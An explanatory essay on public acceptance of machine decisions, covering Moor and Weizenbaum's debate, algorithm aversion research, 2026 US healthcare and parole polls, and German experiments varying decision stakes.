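# Which decisions people will leave to machines: stakes, predictability and the case of life support

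## What it means to leave a decision to a machine

People readily leave some decisions to machines but want humans to make others. A hospital's software books a patient into the next free slot, and nobody asks for a receptionist to confirm it. Suppose software in the same hospital's intensive care unit orders a ventilator switched off, and the patient, who cannot breathe without it, dies. Many people who accept the booking would object to the order. Some would still object even if they learned that the software's decisions in such cases are as good as the doctors'. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers have been asking since the 1970s what these objections are based on.

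The question is hard because the two cases differ in several ways at once. A phone call can fix a wrong booking, but a wrong order to end life support kills the patient. Anyone can check which appointment slot is free, whereas doctors often cannot tell whether a patient would have recovered. The patient can roughly predict what the booking software will do, but probably has no idea how the other program weighs a scan against a blood test. People also see ending treatment as a moral matter, unlike scheduling. Finally, the patient can cancel an appointment, so a person still has final control over the booking. Any of these differences, or a combination, could explain the objection.

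### Delegation, stakes and trust

Delegation means handing a decision, or part of one, to a machine. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, counts the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as part of delegation, along with the allocation of the task. A doctor who reads a monitor has handed over a measurement, and hands over some authority as well if the monitor's software is allowed to change the dose. A delegation boundary is a rule that fixes which decisions a machine may take alone, which need a human and which it may not be involved in.

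In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) answered the objection that machines do not decide anything by distinguishing two senses of making a decision. In the narrow sense, it is just arriving at a choice, as when someone picks any card, and a coin flip can do that. In the broad sense, it includes finding the options, weighing them and choosing on that basis. Moor's example of a machine deciding in the broad sense was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, adjusted the formula's weights as it played more games, and eventually beat a champion.

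Moor also separated the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people could make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the authority. Delegation concerns power, and Moor wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control." So even if a machine is able to judge when a ventilator should be turned off, whether anyone should let it decide remains an open question.

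Stakes are how much harm or benefit follows from a decision, including whether anyone can undo a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues treat severity and reversibility as separate properties of a task. A mistake can be irreversible but minor, such as permanently deleting a holiday photo. A mistake with the ventilator order would be both extremely severe and irreversible.

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Trust is roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and exposed to harm. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not switch it on, because there is no time or setting it up is too much trouble. People can rely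 on a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept relying on a malfunctioning navigation system until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

*Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, accounts for stakes by adding a step in which people weigh their trust against the risk they perceive before forming an intention to rely on the machine. The same amount of trust may then be enough for a booking but far too little for a ventilator. Someone who refuses to leave a ventilator decision to a machine need not trust it any less than someone who lets it handle a booking.

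### Two meanings of "predictable"

When people call a decision too unpredictable for a machine, they may mean that the right answer in that kind of case is hard for anyone, human or machine, to foresee (low outcome predictability). Or they may mean that people can't easily foresee what the machine will do and where it will fail (low machine predictability).

Predicting what a machine will choose is different from knowing which choice is right. If a program always bets on red at roulette, anyone can predict its bet, but not whether it will win. The owner of a sealed coin-sorting machine can see which tray each coin belongs in, but may not be able to predict which worn coins the machine will put in the wrong one.

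*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) defines perceived predictability as how far users feel able to predict a system's behaviour, though that feeling may be mistaken. The researchers first asked 20 online workers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, without mentioning prediction, and most brought it up anyway. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that non-engineers also link understanding a system to predicting what it will do.

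Machine predictability also differs from reliability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out that failure itself may be predictable. A car that never starts below freezing is unreliable, but its owner knows when it will fail. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), predictability depends on whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, so explaining an accident afterwards does not make a machine predictable.

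Moor separates how predictable an outcome is from how clear the standards are for judging it. A bet on a horse race has a clear standard, however hard the race is to predict, because everyone can see which horse won. Other decisions have fuzzy standards. Moor's example is choosing a career, where even hindsight may not settle whether the choice was correct. When standards are clear, a decision maker can build up a record, and few people care about a winning bettor's reasons. When they are fuzzy, the record is harder to judge and the reasons matter more. Moor cites MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could explain which of its 200-odd rules had led to a recommendation. Experts disagreed about some of the right answers, but in a preliminary evaluation they found the program's recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

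The ventilator decision is difficult for two reasons. Doctors may be unable to predict whether the patient would regain consciousness, which is a factual question, and there is no clear standard for judging whether life in the resulting condition would be worth prolonging. It is also hard to keep a record of whether the predictions were right, because once the ventilator is off and the patient has died, nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered.

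### Stakes and outcome predictability together

Crossing stakes with outcome predictability gives four kinds of case:

| | Right answer easy to foresee | Right answer hard to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Booking a routine check-up into a free slot | Picking a song that a listener will enjoy |
| **High stakes** | An implanted defibrillator shocking a heart that has gone into a lethal rhythm | Switching off the ventilator of a patient who might still recover |

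The cells sort particular cases, not whole subjects. An appointment for a suspected tumour belongs in the bottom row.

Stakes alone do not determine which decisions people will leave to machines, since people accept machines in both of the high-stakes cases. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heartbeat and, when it detects a dangerous rhythm, delivers a shock within seconds without anyone's approval. Patients live with these devices for years. Air passengers accept something similar with the autopilot. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites it as a case of people entrusting their lives to an algorithm.

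People accept implanted defibrillators even though a life is at stake, so stakes alone can't explain which decisions people leave to machines. Predictable outcomes may be why they accept the device, but other features could also explain it. The defibrillator acts to keep the patient alive, there is no time to consult a doctor, the patient agreed to the implant, and a cardiologist chose the settings in advance. Familiarity may matter too. Logg and colleagues suggest that people are comfortable with computed weather forecasts partly because such forecasts have been widely used for decades. To find out which features matter, researchers have to vary one while holding the others constant.

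### Weizenbaum and Moor on what computers should never decide

Long before anyone ran such experiments, two writers argued about whether some decisions should never be left to computers. One was Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had written the chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was disturbed by how readily its users took it to be intelligent. His early worry was about responsibility. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) described government and military programs so large, and patched over so many years by people who had since left, that nobody knew what rules they followed. Officials kept acting on the results, though no human took responsibility for them any longer.

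In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum made the case more general. He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes this passage along with his conclusion that the limits on using computers are ethical, and that we should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom as long as we don't know how to make them wise.

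This argument applies even if machines are highly intelligent. The AI pioneer John McCarthy read Weizenbaum's book as saying that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy* that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence. He held that a computer learns about the world through a different kind of experience, so its intelligence stays alien to certain human affairs. He opposed machine psychotherapy even if it "cured" people, and compared it with lobotomy, which in a sense cures people too. He thought patients would come to see themselves as mere objects, a harm that cure rates would not measure.

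Weizenbaum had another test, closer to ordinary caution. As the education writer Stephen Downes summarises it, he wanted people to reject work with side effects that are plainly irreversible and not entirely foreseeable, which is much like the bottom right cell of the table. This test is not easy to apply. Weizenbaum's example was automatic speech recognition, now a feature of every phone, and after half a century people could still argue about whether he was wrong.

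Moor thought that Weizenbaum had turned a factual question into one of principle. In Moor's view, we can find out how well a computer makes a given kind of decision by examining its record and the reasons it can give. Weizenbaum had likened computers to outsiders in a foreign culture. Moor answered that an outsider may lack information but, once informed, can be as competent as anyone. A computer may be very good at treating infections even though it never catches one. Moor also thought that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence.

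Even a competent machine might be the wrong one to decide. Moor considered some tempting rules for limiting computers' decisions and found a counterexample to each. One rule was that computers should leave alone any decision humans want to make, but if computer diagnosis saved many more lives, the doctors' wish to diagnose would have to give way. Another was that humans should keep whatever they do better, but some work is so dull or dangerous that it is worth losing a little competence to spare people from it. The rule that seemed most reasonable to him was that humans must always be able to override the machine. His counterexample was a world where computers drive more safely than people and the accident rate soars whenever people take back the wheel. The only prohibition he kept was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or how to rank them. Humans remain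 responsible for asking whether a computer's other decisions serve those goals.

Deborah Johnson (2025), in a reply titled *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, thinks this boundary cannot hold, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. A program might, for example, turn a one-in-twenty chance of recovery into an order to stop a patient's ventilator. To do so, it must already contain some weighting of that chance against weeks of suffering, and that weighting ranks basic values, whoever put it there. Moor could answer that humans should set the weights. That would help only if they knew the weights existed, and Weizenbaum complained in 1972 that nobody knows this in large systems.

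Moor and Weizenbaum were arguing about what people ought to allow, while most later research is about what people accept. But their disagreement suggests a way to test lay people's views. Good evidence that a machine is competent should persuade them if they think as Moor did, but should leave many of them unpersuaded if they think as Weizenbaum did.

### Aversion, appreciation and three kinds of study

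Researchers call this reluctance algorithm aversion, and they use the term in two senses, which Filiz, Judek and colleagues distinguish in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023). In the strict sense, which they prefer, a person knows that the algorithm does better and chooses the human anyway. In the loose sense, any disapproval of an algorithm counts, whether or not the algorithm is known to be better. Strict aversion leaves people worse off by their own standards, whereas loose aversion may just be sensible caution about an unproven machine.

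Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give more weight to advice because it comes from a machine. Logg and colleagues measure it by asking for an estimate, offering advice and asking again:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, and all received the same advice. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, was told 163 and settled on 153 would have moved 50% of the way to the advice. On average, people moved 45% of the way when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

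This conflicts less with the findings of aversion than it seems to. Logg and colleagues compared a machine's advice with another person's, whereas many earlier studies had people choose between an algorithm and their own judgement, which people tend to overrate. The best-known aversion paper, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), showed that people turn away from an algorithm after they see it make mistakes. Later papers have cited it as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, although participants in its control conditions chose the algorithm more often than the human.

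Much therefore depends on how a study asks its question. A poll of a representative sample shows how common each view is, but it is poor at showing why people hold it. When a poll asks about "AI in medicine", one respondent may think of a booking system and another of a ventilator, and both may answer that they are worried.

In a vignette experiment, people judge short invented cases that differ only in the feature being tested. Half of them might read that a doctor ordered the ventilator off, and half that a machine did. If the versions are assigned at random, a difference in the answers larger than chance would produce comes from that feature. The experiments on withdrawing life support use this method because nobody could run them on real patients. However, participants' answers have no consequences for them, and they may misjudge what they would do at a real bedside. Many vignettes also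 don't specify whether the machine is any better than the human, so they can detect aversion only in the loose sense. Filiz and colleagues make this criticism of four earlier studies of how the framing of a task affects people's use of algorithms.

Filiz and colleagues ran a paid experiment in which participants chose between an algorithm that succeeds 70% of the time and a human expert who succeeds 60% of the time, and earned €4 if their choice succeeded. The algorithm is worth €2.80 on average and the expert €2.40. Participants who pick the expert show strict aversion in their behaviour, because they give up an average of 40 cents and have the figures to know it. The serious consequences of the decision are hypothetical, however. When participants are told that the task is reading medical scans, a failure can cost them €4 but harms no patient.

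## Where the public draws the line in surveys

Many polls cover AI in general, but a few recent ones cover particular tasks. In one of the most detailed, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked 3,488 US adults in late June 2026 about eight jobs that AI might do in healthcare. For each job, respondents could say they would accept AI doing it alone, accept AI if a human did the final review, or want AI to have no part in it.

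In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) found that respondents were most open to AI translating for a patient. For this job, 52% would accept AI with a final human review, 26% would accept it alone, and 12% wanted no AI. Respondents were least open to AI deciding health insurance claims, where 46% wanted no AI and only 5% would let it decide alone.

The other six jobs fall in between. People were mostly open to the administrative ones, which include scheduling appointments and taking notes during them (Heath 2026, *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*), but more hesitant about the medical ones. For six of the jobs, Pew also asked half of its respondents whether a provider should tell patients when AI is doing the work, and it published those answers separately (Pew Research Center 2026). The table combines both sets of answers and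 runs from the most accepted job to the least, though the order of the middle rows is approximate.

| Job for AI | Openness to AI doing it | Want to be told |
|---|---|---|
| Translating for a patient | 78% open (52% with human review, 26% alone); 12% want no AI | not asked |
| Scheduling appointments | Solid majority open | 56% |
| Ordering prescription refills | Open: 86% of upper-income and 59% of lower-income adults | 64% |
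| Taking notes at an appointment | Generally open | 72% |
| Explaining lab results | About half or more open with human review | 80% |
| Analysing scans such as X-rays | About half or more open with human review | 81% |
| Making a diagnosis | Less open; few would accept AI alone | 81% |
| Deciding insurance claims | 46% want no AI; 5% would accept AI alone | not asked |

People can want to be told about AI without rejecting it. They are as likely to want to know when AI reads a scan as when it makes a diagnosis, but they are more willing to accept AI reading the scan. More than half want to know even when AI is only booking their appointment.

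The damage a mistake can do does not seem to explain the bottom row on its own. A refused insurance claim can do serious harm, but the insurer can still reverse it, whereas a tumour that a machine misses on a scan may be untreatable by the time anyone finds it. Translation is the most accepted job of all, even though an error can be deadly, for instance if the doctor never learns about an allergy.

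Distrust of insurers may be part of the explanation. According to a news summary of the poll, *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), at least half of respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies would handle AI in healthcare, compared with 25% for doctors. Someone who pictures an insurer's software may assume the insurer built it to refuse claims, and so object to the insurer as much as to the machine.

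### Discomfort without pessimism

Pew also asked people how they would feel if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments. Sixty percent would be uncomfortable, 30% comfortable, and 10% weren't sure. Pew didn't specify whether the doctor would check the AI's work, which seems to matter a lot. In a Gallup poll that Vaidya (2026) describes in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making such decisions if a clinician could review and override them.

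In Pew's poll, 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI in their own care, but only 36% expected its use in diagnosis and treatment to make patients' health worse. Another 37% expected better outcomes, and 26% expected little difference. At least 24% of adults must therefore be uncomfortable with AI in their own care without expecting it to harm patients' health overall.

This group matters for the disagreement between Moor and Weizenbaum. Moor's test was competence, and these people don't seem to doubt that AI would be competent enough on average. Some of them may worry about other things, such as relationships or privacy. In the poll, 47% of respondents expected AI to damage relationships between patients and providers, against 10% who expected it to improve them, and 51% expected less privacy for health information. Others may believe that AI helps most patients but fear that it will make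 a mistake in their own case, which is a worry about competence. The poll results don't distinguish between these two groups.

Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly selected home addresses, so its samples are better than those of most online polls. *Methodology* (Pasquini, 2026) gives a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. Of the panel members Pew invited, 86% took part, but the response rate falls to 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew weights the answers to match the population on known characteristics such as education. Weighting can't fully correct for other traits that make people willing to join a survey panel, and nearly all of these respondents answered online.

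### Hiring, loans, parole and medicines

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* covers decisions mostly outside medicine. The researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026 about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call without human supervision. Between 45% and 54% said AI should play no part.

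About half the public would exclude AI from the decisions in these five cases, even as an assistant. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist without making the final call, and for parole 26% would. Little more than a third would accept AI in any role in parole decisions, including the few who would let it decide alone. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the survey report, concludes that people are "somewhat comfortable with a role for AI" as long as a human has the final say, but that describes only a minority of the respondents.

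The 46% who want no AI in insurance claims is much closer to the Rutgers figures than to Pew's figure for translation. In insurance claims and the five Rutgers decisions, unlike in translation, an institution decides whether a person gets something they want or need, and often has to turn someone down. People may object to a machine judging them, whatever the stakes. This is only a guess from two polls with different questions and different kinds of sample. The Rutgers respondents had volunteered for an online panel, and the researchers used quotas and weights to make the group resemble the population. Such a sample is more likely than Pew's to differ from the public in ways nobody has measured.

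The polling firm Verasight asked about smaller steps in medical care, several of them involving medicines. It surveyed 1,000 US adults in early May 2026, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The question was "For which of these tasks would you only trust a human healthcare provider", as opposed to an AI agent, and people could tick several answers. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) gives these results:

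| Task | Would only trust a human |
|---|---|
| Adjusting a patient's medicines | 62.9% |
| Responding to worries about medicines | 57.5% |
| Giving emotional support | 54.8% |
| Saying whether a medicine is necessary | 53.3% |
| Interpreting lab results, medication details or health records | 50.9% |
| Advising on diet | 31.8% |

Another 13.4% ticked "none of the above", so roughly one person in eight wouldn't reserve any of these tasks for humans.

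Adjusting medicines and saying whether a medicine is necessary are almost ten points apart, although both require much the same medical knowledge. One difference is that adjusting a dose changes the treatment, while a patient told that a pill is unnecessary can still ask a doctor before giving it up. That fits Moor's distinction between being able to make a decision and having the power to make it. People may also think that changing a dose is harder or more dangerous.

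Survey answers about emotional support are close to those about medicines, even though emotional support involves no dose to get wrong. People may think that a machine would do it badly, or that comfort only counts if it comes from someone who can care.

Half of Verasight's respondents would trust only a human to interpret health data, while about half or more of Pew's were open to AI explaining lab results if a human reviewed its work. Both findings can be true because Verasight didn't offer human review as an option, so respondents who would be happy with an AI interpretation checked by a doctor had no obvious way to say so.

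CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) covers a March 2026 survey of 2,500 US adults, which looked beyond healthcare and institutions to things AI might do for people in their daily lives. People tended to be comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring tasks, such as proofreading or searching online, and less comfortable with AI making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. Unpredictability doesn't easily explain the discomfort about taxes, because the law usually fixes the right answer and an accountant can check it. The stakes may explain it, since a mistake on a tax return can be expensive and the taxpayer has to pay for it.

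### Differences between groups

The American average hides some large differences. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in the *Appendix* to their report, break down the question about people's own doctors:

| Group | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 36% | 54% |
| Women | 24% | 65% |
| Ages 18–29 | 23% | 68% |
| Ages 65 and over | 34% | 57% |
| White adults | 31% | 59% |
| Black adults | 30% | 57% |
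| Hispanic adults | 24% | 64% |
| Asian adults (English speakers only) | 39% | 54% |
| Adults with a postgraduate degree | 41% | 53% |

Adults under 30 are the least comfortable age group, and the share of them who expect AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. Over the same period, people aged 65 and over became more hopeful, and 42% of them now expect AI to improve patients' health. This age pattern may not extend to other subjects, since CBS News found only slight differences by age across its broader list of tasks.

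Income matters even more than sex or age. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* reports that 43% of higher-income adults were comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. A richer patient who doubts a machine's answer may find it easier to get a second opinion, though Pew didn't test that explanation.

On all eight jobs Pew asked about, adults with higher incomes and more education were more open to AI than those with the least. These groups therefore seem to differ more in how much AI they accept overall than in which jobs they object to it doing. Racial differences varied more from job to job. On insurance claims, 65% of Asian adults were open to AI playing some role, compared with 45% of Hispanic, 40% of White and 39% of Black adults. That gap of at least 20 points is much wider than the gap in comfort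 with a doctor who uses AI.

The partisan gap in confidence in AI reversed within two years. In late 2024, Rutgers University found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%, while overall confidence had hardly changed. Both parties had seen the same technology improve, so the swing probably has more to do with politics than with anything people learned about AI. Despite this swing, majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation of AI.

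### Acceptance over time and between countries

Americans' views on AI in medicine have hardly changed as AI has become more capable and more familiar. In December 2022 Pew asked 11,004 adults a very similar question about a provider relying on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Becker's Hospital Review's *60% of Americans uncomfortable with AI in medical care* reports that 60% were uncomfortable then, the same share as in 2026. Expectations about patients' health also stayed almost the same, because the changes among younger and older people largely cancelled out.

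General concern about AI has grown, however. SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026) cites Pew figures showing that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. People can evidently worry more about AI as a whole without becoming more opposed to a particular use of it.

A Swiss study did find falling acceptance of particular uses. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and another 1,488 afterwards, in July and August 2023. Both samples matched the adult Swiss population on age, gender and language region. Both questionnaires began by explaining what AI meant, so that people would have similar systems in mind.

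The researchers asked about seven situations in which AI might make or support a decision. They also distinguished four levels of human control:

- a human decides without AI
- a human decides with help from AI
- AI decides, but a human can intervene
- AI decides on its own

Between the surveys, the share of people who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven situations. The gaps by gender, education level and language region also widened.

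ChatGPT is a plausible cause, since it set off a surge of news coverage and political debate about AI in Switzerland. The study can't prove this because the whole country lived through the same 17 months, which left no group without ChatGPT for comparison. Dropout is an unlikely explanation because it was similar in each wave, at between a fifth and a quarter of those who began the questionnaire. The second survey is more than three years old, and the AI that Swiss people had tried by mid-2023 was far weaker than today's.

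The Swiss decline doesn't necessarily conflict with the flat American figures. Pew's first survey took place a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, so it can't show what Americans thought before the boom. With only two surveys, Pew would also miss a fall in 2023 that had reversed by 2026. Or attitudes toward AI in medicine may change differently from attitudes toward AI in other areas. Baumann and colleagues note that earlier studies consistently place medicine among the areas where people accept AI least, which leaves less room for acceptance to fall.

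It is unclear whether people outside the United States and Switzerland would put the tasks in the same order. Baumann and colleagues warn against applying results from one country to another, because acceptance varies widely and most of the research is American. Pew has asked people in 24 other countries how they feel about AI in general, and Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that concern is lower in many of them than in the United States. That suggests people there might accept more machine decisions overall, but it doesn't show whether someone in Nairobi or Jakarta would also welcome a machine translator and reject a machine that decides insurance claims. The answer may well depend on how people there get medical care and whether they have an insurer.

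### What polls cannot separate

Only 12% of Americans reject AI for translation, while 46% reject it for insurance claims. Several differences between the tasks may explain this. More money may be at stake in a claim, and the right decision may be harder to identify, since two honest reviewers can read a policy differently, while two bilingual people will usually agree on whether a translation is sound. A claim also raises a question of fairness that a translation doesn't. And many people have used a translation app, but few know how an insurer's software works. All of these differences would make people more likely to reject AI for claims, so the 34-point gap can't show how much each one contributes.

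Looking at more tasks helps only a little. In Pew's 2022 survey, partly reprinted by IT-Online, Americans were more open to AI in skin cancer screening than in surgery, pain treatment or mental health support. A missed skin cancer can kill, so screening is another high-stakes use that people are fairly open to, like the implanted defibrillator. But screening differs from surgery in many other ways. For example, the machine looks at a picture without touching the patient, and a doctor can look at the same picture afterwards.

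In 2022, Pew asked people to explain their views on AI and bias. People who thought AI would reduce unfair treatment mostly said that it would judge systematically, without being swayed by who the patient was. Those who disagreed often said that the people who program AI are biased themselves. Such answers show which arguments people find convincing, but people aren't always aware of what drives their reactions. A respondent who mentions bias might object just as strongly to a provably fair machine.

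Pollsters also rarely tell respondents how good the machine is. When Rutgers asked about AI in parole decisions, one person could have objected while imagining a program that predicts reoffending better than any parole board, and another while imagining one barely better than chance. Both would be counted in the same percentage. Only the first person's objection would be algorithm aversion in the strict sense, so the polls can't show how common that is.

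People don't know much about AI. Rutgers University gave respondents 12 statements about AI to mark as accurate or inaccurate, and the average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 46% weren't sure whether a healthcare provider had ever used AI in their care. Many people who answer questions about medical AI have therefore only imagined it.

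Information about the machine changes what people choose. University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes a study in which US adults, given scenarios involving medical AI, were significantly more likely to trust and choose the AI when it performed better, when the US Food and Drug Administration had approved it, and when a clinician was present. Some of the 60% who told Pew they were uncomfortable might have answered differently if Pew had described a well-tested system with a doctor in the room.

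None of the Pew, Rutgers and Verasight polls included a question about switching off a ventilator. The closest was Rutgers' question about priority for a medical procedure, where about half of respondents wanted no AI involved and fewer than one in ten would let it decide alone. But setting priority means choosing between patients who all want treatment, and a patient who isn't chosen may still be treated later.

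## How serious consequences change the choice

The paid experiment by Filiz and colleagues was a first attempt to measure the effect of stakes alone. They ran it in November 2020 with 143 students at a university of applied sciences in Wolfsburg, Germany.

### Six services, from recipes to MRI scans

Each student played a businessperson offering customers a new service, and had to choose either an algorithm or human experts to do the work. A card drawn from a pack determined whether the service succeeded and the student earned the €4. Seven in ten cards were winners for the algorithm, and six in ten for the experts. The students could see the cards, so they had little reason to suspect that the odds were rigged.

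Each student saw one of six services, all with these same odds, and rated how serious the decision was from 0 to 10 before choosing.

| Service | Average seriousness | Chose the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.42 | 46% (11 of 24) |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 48% (12 of 25) |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 55% (12 of 22) |
| Choosing recipes for cooking boxes | 7.87 | 39% (9 of 23) |
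| Matching people on a dating site | 6.33 | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 24% (6 of 25) |

The researchers counted the first three services as serious and the other three as trivial. Students chose the experts 49% of the time for the serious services and 29% for the trivial ones. If the type of service made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about 14 times in 1,000.

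This surprised the researchers. They had predicted that people would think harder when the stakes were higher, and so would be more likely to choose the algorithm because it had better odds.

The pattern is less consistent across individual services than in the averages. Students rated MRI scans as the most serious service, yet they chose the experts slightly less often for scans than for driving or case files. With so few students per service, the top rows would change order if two or three people changed their minds. Recipes also fit poorly in the trivial group, since students rated their seriousness at almost 8 out of 10, perhaps because some were thinking of food allergies.

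A bigger problem is that the services differ in more than their stakes. Computers have forecast the weather for decades, whereas few of these students are likely to have ridden in a driverless car. Criminal cases also raise moral questions that a weather forecast doesn't. In an early version of the paper, *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), the researchers wrote that seriousness was the only difference between the two groups of services. Critics at two conferences and a reviewer for the journal disagreed, and in the published paper the researchers concede that complexity, subjectivity and moral aspects may have played a part.

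Filiz and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations by splitting the six services into two groups of three in all ten possible ways, including by whether the task was familiar and whether it needed empathy. Only the split by seriousness was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the split by how established the technology is came very close (p = 0.056). The two splits also overlap, because driving and criminal case files count as both serious and less established. Six services are too few to separate the effects of these properties.

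The researchers also analysed the students' own ratings of seriousness, regardless of which service they were rating. Each extra point went with a drop of 3.9 percentage points in the chance of choosing the algorithm, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 7.3. They argue that this result holds whatever else the services bring to mind, but those associations could still affect it, because the students who gave the highest ratings were mostly those who had to decide about scans, driving or criminal cases.

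### One business decision, with only the consequences changed

Members of the same group then ran a cleaner test, reported in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026). In spring 2024 they asked 150 students at the same university to imagine being managers at a large company that needs outside advice on a complex decision. In this scenario, an experienced management consultant handles such decisions successfully in 60 cases out of 100, and a specialised computer program does so in 70.

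The students all read the same text except for one passage. Half read that the decision mattered little and would barely change the company's turnover and profit. The other half read that success would improve both significantly, while failure would cut them dramatically and threaten the company's existence.

Thirteen of 75 students (17.3%) chose the consultant when little was at stake, compared with 23 of 75 (30.7%) when the company's survival was at stake. The p-value is 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 6 times in 100 if stakes made no difference. The data are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about zero to 27 percentage points. The researchers had predicted the direction this time, which makes the result somewhat more convincing. Still, almost 70% chose the program even when failure could ruin the company.

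Among the 99 business students the gap was much wider, at 12% against 36% (p = 0.008). The researchers suggest that these students may have been more familiar with such decisions, and they treat the result as confirming their hypothesis. However, the other 51 students chose the consultant less often when much was at stake (6 of 28) than when little was (7 of 23). These groups are tiny, so the reversal may be due to chance. But the hypothesis was about all of the students, and the result for all of them is borderline.

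As in the first experiment, the high stakes were imaginary. A successful decision earned €1 in both groups, so choosing the consultant cost a student 10 cents on average, whether the company faced a small dip in profit or bankruptcy. Filiz and colleagues suggest a future experiment in which each person faces both decisions and earns more for getting the serious one right. The larger reward might make people pay more attention to the odds or make them more cautious about the machine.

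The experiment also covers only some kinds of decision. Both versions of the text stressed that the decision was complicated and depended partly on chance, so neither resembles the case of the implanted defibrillator, where the stakes are high but the right response is easy to foresee.

### What choosing the human costs

When people choose an expert who succeeds less often than the machine, the price depends on the stakes. If a failure costs the same whoever is responsible for it, then:

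expected cost of choosing the expert = (machine's success rate − expert's success rate) × cost of a failure

If a machine succeeds 70% of the time and an expert 60%, choosing the expert raises the chance of failure by 10 percentage points. This costs an extra €100 on average if a failure costs €1,000, and €100,000 if a failure costs €1 million.

Filiz and colleagues call this the tragedy of algorithm aversion, because people reject the algorithm most often when rejecting it does the most damage. An earlier version of the 2026 paper, *When it really matters* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the business experiment had confirmed the tragedy.

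Most of the damage would occur even if stakes had no effect on anyone's choice, so the practical problem doesn't depend on whether the gap in the business experiment is real. Suppose 17.3% of people choose the expert when a failure costs €1,000. The average loss across everyone is about €17 per decision. If the same share choose the expert when a failure costs €1 million, the average loss is €17,300, a thousand times as much. If the share then rises to 30.7%, the loss rises to €30,700, which is less than double.

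The case for the machine assumes that its failures are no worse than the expert's. In 100 decisions the machine fails 30 times and the expert 40 times. If each of the expert's failures costs €1 million and each of the machine's costs €1.5 million, the machine's total is €45 million and the expert's is €40 million, so the expert is the better choice. This is true whenever the machine's failures cost over a third more than the expert's. A patient might suspect a similar difference with scans, for instance that doctors overlook faint tumours while a program occasionally misses one that anybody could see. The experiments rule this out by treating every failure as equal, but patients usually can't check whether the failures are equally serious.

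### Stakes beside accuracy, price and speed

In both of these experiments the machine was better by the same ten points, so they can't show how much stakes matter compared with other factors. Law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch varied several factors at once in an online experiment with about 4,000 people, which they summarise in *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, published by the policy institute Brookings.

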